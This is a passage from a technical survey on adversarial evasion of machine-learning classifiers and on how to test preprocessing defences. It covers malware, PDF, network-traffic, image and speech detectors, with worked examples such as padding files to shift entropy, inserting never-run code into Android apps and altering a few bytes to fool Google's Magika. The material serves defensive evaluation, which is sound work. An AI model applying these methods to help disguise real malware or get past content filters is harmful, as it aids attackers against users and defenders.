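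There is therefore no good evidence that any of these representations withstands an attack adapted to it. An engineer can pick candidates by accuracy and by what the extractor discards, then run the missing comparison by training a similar classifier on each and attacking it with gradients passed all the way back to the waveform. The error rate should be recorded at several signal-to-noise ratios, such as 20, 30 and 40 decibels. Testing with random noise at the same levels shows how much of the error comes from noise alone. If the recordings will arrive through a codec, the attack should include that codec in its search.

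## Judging features taken from files and network traffic

An attacker who disguises malicious software or traffic has to keep it working. A program with one wrong byte may not start, and a server may ignore packets that break its protocol, whereas a recording with slightly altered samples still plays and a photograph with altered pixels still opens. But the attacker doesn't have to keep the change small, because hardly anyone looks at the bytes of a program.

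### What a realisable change has to satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on an attacker who turns an object x, such as a program or document, into an altered version x′:

1. Available transformations. The attacker can make only certain kinds of change, such as adding code but not removing it.
2. Preserved meaning. The altered object must still do what the attacker needs. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means passing a set of tests.
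3. Plausibility. A person who inspects x′ should take it for an ordinary program or document.
4. Robustness to preprocessing. The change must survive automatic steps that come before the classifier, such as the removal of code that never runs.

A reviewer can use this list to judge a published attack. For example, one attack on Windows malware detectors inserted system function calls that do nothing, such as reading zero bytes. The program still works, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender can filter out these calls before classification.

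These constraints usually prevent an attacker from changing one feature at a time. If the attacker wants a feature change d, the result is

t(x′) = t(x) + d + η,

where η contains the *side-effect features*, which change only because x′ has to satisfy the constraints. For example, a new function call needs valid parameters, and the code that prepares them may add features of its own. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they can help the attacker or get in the way.

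### Adding bytes to a small file

Suppose a detector uses a file's size, its byte histogram (how often each byte value occurs) and its entropy, which measures how evenly the file uses the byte values. If pᵢ is the share of bytes with value i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits per byte. Compressed and encrypted files have high entropy, so detectors may treat it as a warning sign.

A 1,000-byte file contains four nonzero byte values, 250 times each, so its entropy is 2 bits per byte. The attacker wants to lower the entropy and can safely append bytes, so they try zeros.

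| Zeros appended | File size | Share of zeros | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 250 | 1,250 | 20% | 2.32 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3,000 | 4,000 | 75% | 1.31 |

The first 250 zeros raise the entropy because the file then uses five values evenly instead of four. By the time the entropy has fallen to 1.31, the file is four times its original size. No feature can change alone here, because the histogram determines both the size and the entropy.

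Now suppose the detector adds the entropy to 0.2 times the size in thousands of bytes and flags any file that scores above 2. The original file scores 2.2. If an attacker could edit the entropy feature directly, setting it to 1.31 would lower the score to 1.51. Adding 3,000 zeros to the real file gives the same entropy but also increases the size, so the score is 2.11, and no number of zeros brings it below 2.1. However, adding 1,000 copies of a value that the file already contains lowers the entropy to 1.55 and the score to 1.95, so the detector doesn't flag the file. A tester who tried only zeros would wrongly conclude that the detector was safe.

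Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some feature change within the limits that real objects obey also fools the classifier. Proving that no such change exists therefore rules out real attacks, provided the limits are wide enough to include every feature change that a real object can produce. Failing to find one in a search doesn't prove that none exists. A feature change within these limits that fools the classifier guarantees a real attack if the attacker can modify the object to give its features any permitted values. This is roughly true of pixels but not of the file above.

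### Raw bytes and engineered features in malware detection

Some malware detectors, such as the neural network MalConv, read a program's bytes directly. An attacker can append unused bytes to the end of a Windows program and choose the value of each one independently. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, this attack has no side-effect features, but preprocessing that removes redundant bytes may defeat it.

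Engineered features can complicate each change an attacker makes. DREBIN, a malware detector for Android apps, is a linear classifier whose features record whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses or components. To add one of these items convincingly, the attacker also has to add code that uses it.

Pierazzi and colleagues did this automatically. They cut pieces of code from harmless apps, along with everything each piece depends on, and inserted them into malicious ones. They put each piece behind a condition that is always false, so the new code never ran. Automatic analysis can't easily tell that the condition is false, so a filter for unused code would probably keep the piece. Before inserting a piece, they estimated its side effects by putting it into a nearly empty app and recording the resulting features. They discarded pieces that made an app look more malicious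 overall.

They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly over the features. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) gives the usual reason for this defence, that an attacker should then have to manipulate more features. A single change is enough if one feature contributes the whole score, but the attacker may need many changes if ten features contribute equally.

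The attack succeeded every time against both detectors, though it needed more feature changes against Sec-SVM. The apps altered to evade each detector hardly differed in size and complexity, probably because one piece of code can add many features at once. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds in most cases. Sec-SVM also detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 unaltered malicious apps in the test set, compared with 5,330 for the ordinary version.

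The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-editing tool crashed. The researchers checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the attack's design to preserve the malicious behaviour. Even so, the result shows that the number of changed features is a poor measure of an attacker's effort.

Because this attack only adds features, a natural defence is a *monotonic* classifier, whose malware score cannot fall when an app gains features. Pierazzi and colleagues cite one such classifier for Windows malware, which lowered the detection rate by 13% on average and caused many false alarms.

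### Magika: 1,536 bytes of any file

Google's Magika is a neural network that identifies a file's type from raw bytes. It reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of the file. It does not read the other 99.95% of a three-megabyte file, so an attacker can change that part without affecting the output. Gmail uses Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment, so an attacker who makes a PDF look like another type may avoid the PDF scanner.

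Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked the bytes that Magika does read. The public version had the same weights as the one in Gmail, so they had full knowledge of the Gmail model. When they ignored whether the file still worked, changing five bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. To keep files valid, they then restricted the changes to places where the format tolerates them, such as comments in a PDF or file names in a ZIP archive. Changing 13 bytes was then enough for the same success rate across seven common formats.

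With Google's permission, they also sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. It arrived, but they had to remove the file extension and had chosen a file that popular antivirus programs didn't recognise. This single demonstration doesn't show how often the attack would work.

Nasr and colleagues then assumed that Google kept its deployed model secret and tested several defences. Retraining the same network from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of a ten-byte attack to 35% when the attacker had only one substitute model to practise on. More substitutes made the attack much more effective.

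Another defence kept secret the byte offsets at which the classifier starts reading. The researchers moved each offset by up to a few hundred bytes. Attacks made for a single substitute classifier then transferred to the real one much less often. But when the attacker trained up to 4,096 substitutes with random offsets and searched for changes that fooled them all, the success rate rose above 90%. Sending probe files to narrow down the offsets reduced the computation the attacker needed.

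For adversarial training, the researchers used files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. Each model became more robust to changes of the size it had seen in training, but attacks that altered more bytes succeeded nearly 100% of the time. Training with up to 10 altered bytes lowered accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97%, and training with up to 15 lowered it to below 90%.

These limits are far smaller than what an attacker can change. In most common binary formats, Nasr and colleagues could free up more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes to be changed arbitrarily.

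Google deployed a different defence, which passes each 16-byte block through one round of AES encryption with a secret key before classification. This step is reversible, so it discards no information, but an attacker without the key can't easily predict how a change to the file will alter the classifier's input. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The defence doesn't protect against an attacker who learns the key, and even random changes sometimes fooled the classifier if they were large.

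Magika and DREBIN both failed against attackers who had full knowledge of the classifier and kept the file valid. Their results don't show whether raw bytes or engineered features are safer, because the tasks, files and attacks all differed.

### Network flows with contradictory features

Network detectors often classify *flows*, which are summaries of the packets exchanged between two computers. Typical features are the total number of bytes, the average packet length and the time between packets. Many researchers test a trained detector by changing these summaries directly, but a real attacker on the network can only change packets. These tests differ from the traffic attack described earlier, which poisoned the detector's training data.

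In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) examined both kinds of change. They trained a small neural network on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of labelled traffic, and it detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service flows. They then changed its inputs with two gradient attacks, one single-step and one iterative, moving each selected feature by up to a tenth of its normal range.

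They also checked the altered records against rules that should hold for any flow. For example, the average packet length must lie between the shortest and the longest, and the variance must equal the square of the standard deviation. All the unaltered records passed. The last column below counts only evasions that broke none of the rules.

| Features changed | Attack | Evaded the detector | Evaded without breaking a rule |
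|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Single-step | 61.4% | 60.2% |
| Timing | Iterative | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Volume | Single-step | 72.4% | 0.9% |
| Volume | Iterative | 81.3% | 0.02% |
| Both | Single-step | 60.8% | 0.9% |
| Both | Iterative | 80.8% | 0.1% |

Nearly all the apparently successful attacks on the volume features rely on records that the extractor could never produce. They show that the classifier is sensitive to its inputs, but not that anyone could evade it by sending packets.

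When Espindola and colleagues changed the timing and length of the packets and extracted the features again, every record satisfied the rules. This is expected, because the extractor computes all the statistics from the same packets. The researchers don't report how often these records evaded the detector, so the experiment doesn't show how vulnerable the detector is.

The last column doesn't show this either. The attacks ignored the rules, some of which only require two copies of the same byte total to agree. An attack that changed both copies together might succeed much more often. But a record can also obey every rule and still describe traffic that is now harmless, such as a flood sent too slowly to do damage. A packet-level test should probably start with timing, since many of the timing evasions broke no rule and senders can delay their own packets.

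### Dropping features and merging equivalents

Engineers often remove features that add little accuracy, which can help an attacker who has several ways to achieve the same thing. If "money" and "cash" tend to appear in the same spam emails, a selection method may keep only "money", and a spammer can then write "cash" instead. This substitution would not work against a filter that gave both words equal weight.

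Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, argue that the usual measure of an attacker's effort doesn't account for replacing a feature with an equivalent one. It adds up the changes in all the features, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one for each word. They propose a measure that treats equivalent words as interchangeable, so this swap counts as no change.

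Researchers tested four types of classifier on the public Enron email collection, using between 5 and 1,000 word features. In most cases, the classifier reached its lowest error with more features when spammers tried to evade it than when they didn't. An engineer who chooses the number of features using ordinary test emails is therefore likely to keep too few.

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) similarly reports that malware detection networks with very few features were easy to fool, probably because each feature then has more influence. When the researchers kept features that ranked low by mutual information, a measure of how much a feature reveals about the label, attacks on networks with larger sets of these features succeeded 70.1% to 87.6% of the time. Keeping the highest-ranked features sometimes made the network harder to fool.

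Other studies favour smaller feature sets. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) argues that feature selection can mitigate evasion, and judges this by the average distortion an attacker needs. In *Feature Vulnerability and Robustness Assessment against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks*, McCarthy, Andriotis and colleagues found that a traffic detector was more robust with fewer features. They recommend a set of 20, although it lowered accuracy without an attack from about 100% to 85%. But they changed only the values in the feature table, not the traffic itself. Their set includes the source port, which the sending computer can usually choose freely, so the test may have favoured features that are easy to change in practice.

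Meymani and Razavi-Far had mixed results with malware data, and their attack was even less realistic because it added the same number to every standardised feature. Two of their four reduction methods helped fairly consistently, while another made decision trees more vulnerable to this attack. They scored each method by how much it lessened the accuracy loss under attack, which can be misleading. If accuracy falls from 95% to 60% without reduction and from 70% to 50% with it, the method scores well even though it makes the classifier less accurate both with and without the attack.

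Merging equivalent features is safer than dropping them. Li and Vorobeychik suggest replacing "money" and "cash" with a single feature that records whether either word appears, so that swapping one for the other doesn't change the classifier's input. They report that merging features this way made classifiers significantly harder to evade. A spammer can still look for a synonym or misspelling outside the group.

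Merging features doesn't help if it covers substitutions other than the ones an attacker makes. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compares two detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 uses 6,087 features, each recording whether the file contains an object at a particular place in its internal structure. Its successor, Hidost, merges places with similar meanings, which leaves 961 features. An attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects got 84 of 100 files past SL2013 and 98 past Hidost. The detectors also differ in other ways, so merging may not explain the gap.

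### Training on real files or on altered features

A defender can also retrain a classifier on attacks. This takes four steps, which the defender repeats until the attack finds nothing new or a set number of rounds is over:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Attack it with the malicious training examples.
3. Add the successful evasions to the training data with the correct label.
4. Train it again.

The slower version makes working files. Tong and colleagues used EvadeML, the attack described above, which can produce up to 960 variants of each PDF and run them in an isolated system to check that they are still malicious. The other version is much faster because it changes only the feature values, but it may train the classifier on combinations that no working malware has.

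They therefore tried a compromise that forbids changes to *conserved features*, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. For example, if a file launches its attack through a script, deleting the object that contains the script makes the file harmless. An automatic search found eight such features in SL2013 and seven in Hidost.

The table gives the share of 100 malicious PDFs that EvadeML failed to disguise after each kind of training. PDFRate detects malicious PDFs from their content and metadata. The researchers tested it with numerical features and with features that record only whether a value is zero.

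| Detector | No retraining | Altered features | Altered features, conserved ones fixed | Working PDFs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, zero or not | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not needed |

Feature-level training was enough for PDFRate but not for the two detectors based on file structure. Holding the conserved features fixed closed most or all of the gap, which suggests that simple feature-level training had trained those detectors on examples that no real file could produce. The evidence that simple feature-level training is enough against EvadeML comes from only one version of PDFRate, because the other was already fully robust to EvadeML.

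Replacing counts and sizes with yes-or-no values raised robustness to EvadeML from 2% to 100%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. One likely reason is that an attacker can inflate a count by adding objects, but extra copies don't change a feature that is already "yes".

Training on working PDFs also protected less well against other attacks than training on altered features. MalGAN, which only adds features, succeeded every time against most of the detectors trained on working PDFs, while those trained with conserved features held fixed detected all its examples. The researchers didn't turn these examples into PDFs, although adding the matching objects should be possible. A separate attack on real files exploited an error in PDFRate's feature extractor, which failed to recognise names written in an alternative notation that PDF readers accept. The numerical version of PDFRate resisted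 30% of these attacks when trained on EvadeML's files and all of them when trained on altered features.

Conserved features alone are not enough for a detector. A classifier that used only SL2013's eight conserved features withstood EvadeML but missed 11% of ordinary malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones. A classifier that used eight statistically selected features instead had poor robustness, and only three of its features were conserved. Attackers could also hide scripts in places that SL2013 and Hidost don't examine, because these detectors have features only for common locations.

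Feature-level training is therefore a reasonable starting point when the defender can list the features the attacker must preserve and hold them fixed during training. In several of these tests it reduced detection at very low false-alarm rates, so the defender should recheck the error rates on ordinary files after training. The defender then needs to test the detector against at least two different attacks that produce working files, including one that spells the essential parts differently or puts them in unusual places.

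## Testing the complete pipeline and the transformations meant to protect it

A detector for files, pictures or sound can withstand one attack and fail against another. The extractor complicates testing further because it can make an attack fail without making the system harder to fool. A tester can catch such misleading failures by running several attacks in a fixed order, with the same limit on each.

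### The order of the tests

1. Fix the budget on the original input. For a picture, this means a norm, a limit and the resolution of the upload. For a program or document, it means the changes that keep it working.
2. Attack the classifier alone, starting from the derived features of each test input. Convert every successful change back into a change to the original input (the pseudo-inverse does this for resizing), because a distance between features can't be compared with the budget.
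3. Attack the whole pipeline with gradients, passing them back through the extractor to the original features.
4. Attack the whole pipeline with queries only, first with a standard attack and then with one adapted to the extractor.
5. Save every successful result as an ordinary file, load it again and run the deployed extractor and classifier on it. Discard results that no longer fool the system, exceed the budget or don't work.
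6. Compare the attacks input by input, and count an input as fooled if any attack fooled it.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends the counting rule in step 6, because an attacker can try every attack and keep whichever works. If two attacks each fool a different half of the test inputs, the accuracy measured against each attack alone is 50%, but the accuracy against an attacker who uses both is zero.

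The attacks will usually disagree, and the disagreements are informative.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Attacks fool the classifier alone, but the gradient attack on the pipeline fails | The extractor removes the changes that the attack needs, or it spoils the gradients. |
| Queries succeed where gradients fail | The gradients are wrong or useless, since an attacker with full knowledge could have used queries too. |
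| Gradients succeed where queries fail | The query attack is weak or ignores the extractor. |
| The pipeline needs a smaller change than the classifier alone | The extractor amplifies some changes, or it moves ordinary inputs closer to a wrong answer. |
| Results stop working in step 5 | No real input has those features, saving the file undid the change, or the test used a different extractor from the deployed one. |

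Khalid and colleagues tested averaging filters as a defence for a traffic-sign classifier. The filters cancelled three standard attacks, but an attack that took the filter into account succeeded.

### A sevenfold protection that came from the test

Sitawarin and colleagues report an example of the same error. A standard query attack needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.7 to fool an ImageNet classifier, and 28.5 when an ordinary resizing step was added before the classifier. An engineer could easily mistake this for a sevenfold increase in robustness.

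The attack starts from a picture with a wrong label and moves it towards the original until the label is about to change back. It then adds random noise to this borderline picture many times and uses the versions that keep the wrong label to estimate the best direction for the next move. If the resizer keeps some pixels and discards the rest, most of that noise never reaches the classifier. The changes to the discarded pixels still remain in the final picture and add to its distance from the original.

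The 28.5 matches the result for resizing from 1024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping single pixels, with the attack at its default settings. With the best settings, the result was the 16.5 reported earlier, and it fell to 3.7 when the attack took the resizing into account. So poor settings account for a factor of about 1.7, and changes to pixels that the resizer discards account for a factor of 4.5.

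The next table shows the same attack with other steps in front of the classifier. "Adapted" means the attacker took the step into account.

| Step before the classifier | Default settings | Best settings | Adapted, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing, single pixels kept | 28.5 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Rounding to 256 levels | 29.1 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 32.3 | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 29.2 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

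The second row is the clearest evidence that the test was flawed. Ordinary image files already store 256 levels, so this step adds no protection, yet the default attack needed a change of 29.1. Its trial changes were probably so small that rounding removed many of them. In the last row, the adapted attack needed less than half the change it needed without compression. It still required careful settings, because its result with the default settings was 22.2.

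More queries don't correct the error. Sitawarin and colleagues ran another attack with 500 to 50,000 queries per picture and found that the distance levelled off after about 10,000. With resizing, the unadapted version of the attack remained about 4.5 times worse at every query count.

They conclude in their summary that adapted attacks recover the strength they have against the classifier alone. This is true of the steps in the table but not of compression by neural networks, where the adapted attack's distances were between 6.6 and 15.8, compared with 24.0 to 32.7 for the unadapted attack. The adapted attack relies on a step giving the same result when applied twice as when applied once, which is not true of neural compression.

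The attack also recovered less when several steps were applied in sequence. In a harder test, where the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, adapting to a chain of resizing, cropping and rounding to 256 levels reduced the average distance only from 122.4 to 97.9. Real systems usually contain such chains, so a query attack that performs poorly on one is weak evidence that the system is safe, and the gradient attack in step 3 matters more.

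### Steps without useful gradients

Gradient attacks fail when the feature extractor rounds values. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient gives no direction in which to change the image, and the attack never moves from the original image. JPEG compression causes the same problem.

Athalye and colleagues correct this with a differentiable substitute. Software that trains or attacks a network first computes the output in a forward pass, then works out the derivatives in a backward pass. The attack runs the real extractor t in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth function in the backward pass. When t returns something close to its input, as rounding and noise removal do, the simplest substitute is the identity, which passes the gradient through unchanged:

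∇ₓ f(t(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = t(x).

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.42, the system rounds it to the nearest fifteenth, and the classifier changes its answer when the rounded value exceeds 0.45. The pixel rounds to 6/15, or 0.400, and the true derivative of the rounding function there is zero. An attacker who replaces rounding with the identity function when computing the gradient finds that the pixel should be brighter. Increasing it by 0.01 to 0.43 changes nothing, because it still rounds to 0.400. A second step brings it to 0.44, which rounds to 7/15, or 0.467, and the answer changes.

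The real extractor has to stay in the forward pass. If the attacker replaces it in both passes, the attack fools a smoothed copy of the system, and Athalye and colleagues found that such attacks worked much less well, or not at all, against the real system.

Some steps need a more specific substitute. Thermometer encoding turns each brightness value into a row of zeros and ones, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes six ones and four zeros. Its designers reported that a model using it without adversarial training had 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual slope in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

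"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the attacker's gradients missing, random or numerically unusable. The paper's attacks completely defeated six of those seven and partly defeated the other.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the gradients are misleading:

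- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

The designers' own results for thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed the second sign. Accuracy was 80% under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network.

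The first sign applies only to white-box attacks on the system under test. Single-step attacks did more damage to gradient histograms when they transferred from another network, but that result has other explanations.

A substitute for the extractor's gradients can also help check the true gradients, if the extractor has them. If they are sound, an attack that uses them should do at least as well as one that uses the cruder substitute. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that true gradients always did better for its image models, and concludes that the gradients were not the problem. This is a good check, but the paper applied it to only two images, one of a panda and one of a frog.

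None of these signs is conclusive, and a system without them can still have an undiscovered weakness. But a tester who sees any of them should improve the attack before concluding that the defence works.

### Compression and other image transformations

Some engineers add a step to the extractor to remove perturbations. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared five such steps on ImageNet. The three simple ones were averaging the predictions for random crops, rounding to eight brightness levels, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuild the picture. Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and finds the smoothest picture that roughly fits them. Quilting replaces small patches with similar ones from a collection of a million cut from clean photographs.

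Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the network and 90% by someone who didn't, but neither attacker knew about the transformation. The researchers expected total variance minimisation and quilting to resist attacks well because both are random and hard to differentiate. Those properties obstruct gradient attacks even if the classifier is no harder to fool.

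Athalye and colleagues substituted the identity function for the transformation when computing gradients, averaged over the randomness, and could then make the system give any wrong label they chose. Accuracy under the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues considered. *Mitigating Advanced Adversarial Attacks with More Advanced Gradient Obfuscation Techniques* (2020) reports a similar result for six existing transformations, including JPEG compression, rounding and total variance minimisation. After 50 rounds of an attack with substitute gradients, accuracy was below 5% for all but one of the six.

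The transformations also make the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures. ResNet-50's accuracy was about 76% without them. When Guo and colleagues trained it on transformed pictures, its accuracy was 69.7% with quilting, 66.3% with total variance minimisation and 65.4% with cropping.

A newer method, diffusion purification, adds random noise to the picture and then uses a neural network to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The removal takes many steps, so computing exact gradients takes a lot of time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore describes an adaptive attack that treats the whole purifier as the identity function.

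Treating a purifier as the identity function when computing gradients is a reasonable first test, but a purifier that survives it may still fail against exact gradients. PixelDefend, an older purifier, replaced each picture with a more probable one nearby. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy under attack, but even an attack using the identity approximation reduced this to 9%.

As of 2026, there is no good case for using JPEG compression or rounding to protect a classifier against an informed attacker. Diffusion purifiers may do better, but tests of them should include attacks that use exact gradients, at least on a small sample of images.

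### Transforming sound to detect an attack

In *WaveGuard*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) instead use transformations to detect attacks. Their system transcribes a recording before and after a transformation and raises an alarm if the transcripts differ too much. A mild transformation should disrupt a fragile perturbation without greatly changing the transcript of ordinary speech. Hussain and colleagues claim that some transformations work even against an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

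Such an attacker needs a perturbation δ that produces the target phrase in both transcripts. The attack therefore minimises

ℓ(x + δ, target) + ℓ(g(x + δ), target),

where g is the transformation and ℓ measures how far the recogniser is from writing the target. The next table shows the result for the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. The limits and changes are for the largest change to any sample, on a scale where samples run from −32,768 to 32,768. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

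| Transformation | Attack limit | Average change | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 50.0% |
| Rounding | 500 | 215 | 50.0% |
| Lower sampling rate and back | 500 | 342 | 50.0% |
| Linear prediction | 500 | 500 | 86.0% |
| Linear prediction | 4,000 | 2,167 | 50.0% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 500 | 500 | 95.5% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 1,000 | 1,000 | 84.0% |
| Mel spectrogram and back | 4,000 | 2,461 | 50.0% |

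Without the detector, an average change of 81 was enough to fool the recogniser. Converting the sound to a mel spectrogram and back forced the attacker to make a change about 30 times as large. Linear prediction, which describes each short window of sound with a formula that predicts a sample from earlier ones, had a similar effect. A listener would clearly hear changes of this size.

However, the attack may not have been as strong as possible. The identity substitute worked for filtering and rounding but not for the last two transformations, so Hussain and colleagues wrote differentiable versions of both. Turning a mel spectrogram back into sound requires estimating the phases repeatedly, and long repeated calculations are a known source of unusable gradients.

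Some results also suggest that the attack's search method worked poorly. At a limit of 500, the attack on the mel version produced the exact target phrase from the untransformed recording only 34% of the time, although far smaller changes always succeeded when there was no detector. Producing the phrase while also evading the detector is harder, but a better search might have done both with less noise.

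The detector doesn't alter the transcript that the user receives, so it reduces accuracy only through false alarms. It also needs a second transcription. On the researchers' processor, the mel conversion added 0.57 seconds to a 2.54-second transcription.

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives little reason to trust audio transformations that nobody has tested against adaptive attacks. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that compression with EnCodec stopped almost every attack on an audio-language model. However, the attack did not account for compression, and the paper warns that an informed attacker could get past it. The codec attacks described earlier got past moderate compression by including it in the search. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) likewise finds that the apparent protection from neural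 codecs depends on how the tester formulates the attack.

Converting features back into sound can also help the attacker. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) changes learned speech features and turns them back into sound with a vocoder, a neural network built for that purpose. Researchers made the examples for one size of the Whisper recogniser and tested them on other sizes and on two different architectures. The attack transferred better than the alternatives they tried, including when adversarial training or preprocessing protected the target. Researchers should test WaveGuard's mel conversion against this kind of attack before anyone relies on it.

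### Random preprocessing

If the extractor changes every input randomly, the attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive. One defence resized each 299-pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they called an attack on a much larger set of combinations computationally impossible.

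An attacker doesn't have to try every combination. The aim is a picture that fools the classifier on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

At every step, the attack draws several random versions of the transformation t and averages their gradients. Averaging 25 draws reduces the random error in the gradient to a fifth of what it is with one draw. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of this defence from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong all ten times they tested it.

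A defense that combines many random steps is harder to test well. The Barrage of Random Transforms draws from ten groups of image changes, such as swirling, zooming, added noise and JPEG compression, and applies them in random order. Its designers reported accuracy under attack 24 times that of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) reports that the designers' attack used approximate gradients, which worked poorly for these transformations. A stronger attack with exact gradients showed that the reported accuracy was too optimistic.

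The 2020 study of six transformations proposes random steps that change the picture so much that the identity is no longer a good substitute for them, and reports that they stop the attack. This result covers only one substitute, so a tester should look for a better one.

Randomness seems more useful against attackers who can only submit queries. Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies in which a little random noise hindered all the label-only attacks of the time, because it made the labels near a boundary unreliable. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also reports that attacks needed more iterations or larger perturbations, while the classifier lost little accuracy at moderate noise levels. Only the larger perturbations count as robustness, since extra iterations just take the attacker more computing time.

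A random system also lets an attacker succeed by submitting the same picture repeatedly. If a picture fools the system 20% of the time and the attacker can submit it ten times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 89%. A content filter that lets users upload the same picture again therefore needs a much lower error rate per attempt than one that blocks an account after the first failed attempt.

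### Adversarial training through the extractor

Adversarial training makes no attempt to remove the perturbation. For a complete pipeline, it minimises the average of

max over allowed δ of ℓ(f(t(x + δ)), y),

where ℓ is the classification loss and y the true label. The perturbation comes before t, so training covers every change that the budget permits, including changes that the extractor amplifies. Perturbing the features instead risks training on examples that no input could produce, as with the PDF detectors.

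Adversarial training was one of two defences that Athalye and colleagues tested but could not show to be weaker than claimed. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an adversarially trained network was only 47% accurate on CIFAR-10, but several of the other defences fell to 0%.

The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. Guo and colleagues tested a network trained on single-step adversarial examples and found that it was 69.2% accurate under a single-step attack but only 5.1% accurate under an iterative one. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had the same fault, because its designers trained it against their own weak attack. A stronger attack cut its accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

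Adding a separate transformation to a robust classifier can make it easier to attack. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put three neural denoisers in front of adversarially trained networks and found that the denoisers could reduce accuracy under white-box attack. The denoisers had learned to clean pictures made to fool the classifier alone, and attacks on the whole pipeline made them add noise instead. In one test, denoising increased the attacked pictures' average distance from the originals from 7.51 to 18.68.

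Training the denoisers on attacks that passed through both parts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Zhou and colleagues then added a penalty for distortion inside the network and reported a further improvement.

A transformation has helped in at least one case. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) tested many transformations of waveforms and features against adaptive attacks. Combining a transformation with adversarial training didn't always help, but combining it with a new feature transformation improved accuracy by 13.62% over adversarial training alone in a complete white-box setting. The new transformation also multiplied the computation needed for an attack by about 100. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most defences, and the result should be tested independently with newer attacks.

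Gains can also be small. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports improvements of 1.1% to 3.7% on three image datasets from training networks on perturbations that survive random transformations.

Adversarial training through the extractor requires extra computation and often reduces accuracy somewhat, as with Magika. It also protects mostly against changes of the kind and size used in training, a limit that *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs* still notes for speech in 2026. Even so, it has stronger evidence behind it than any transformation in this section, provided the changes allowed in training match those attackers will make.

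### What secrecy about preprocessing buys

A company can refuse to say how its system prepares inputs. Sitawarin and colleagues tested public image models that returned only a label and measured how long an attacker would need to discover the preparation steps.

The attacker first searches for two pictures that differ by one brightness step in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change that reaches the classifier will probably give both pictures the same label. The attacker then guesses an extractor and alters both pictures in ways that the guessed extractor would discard. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so the labels still differ. If it is wrong, some of the alteration reaches the classifier and at least one label will probably change.

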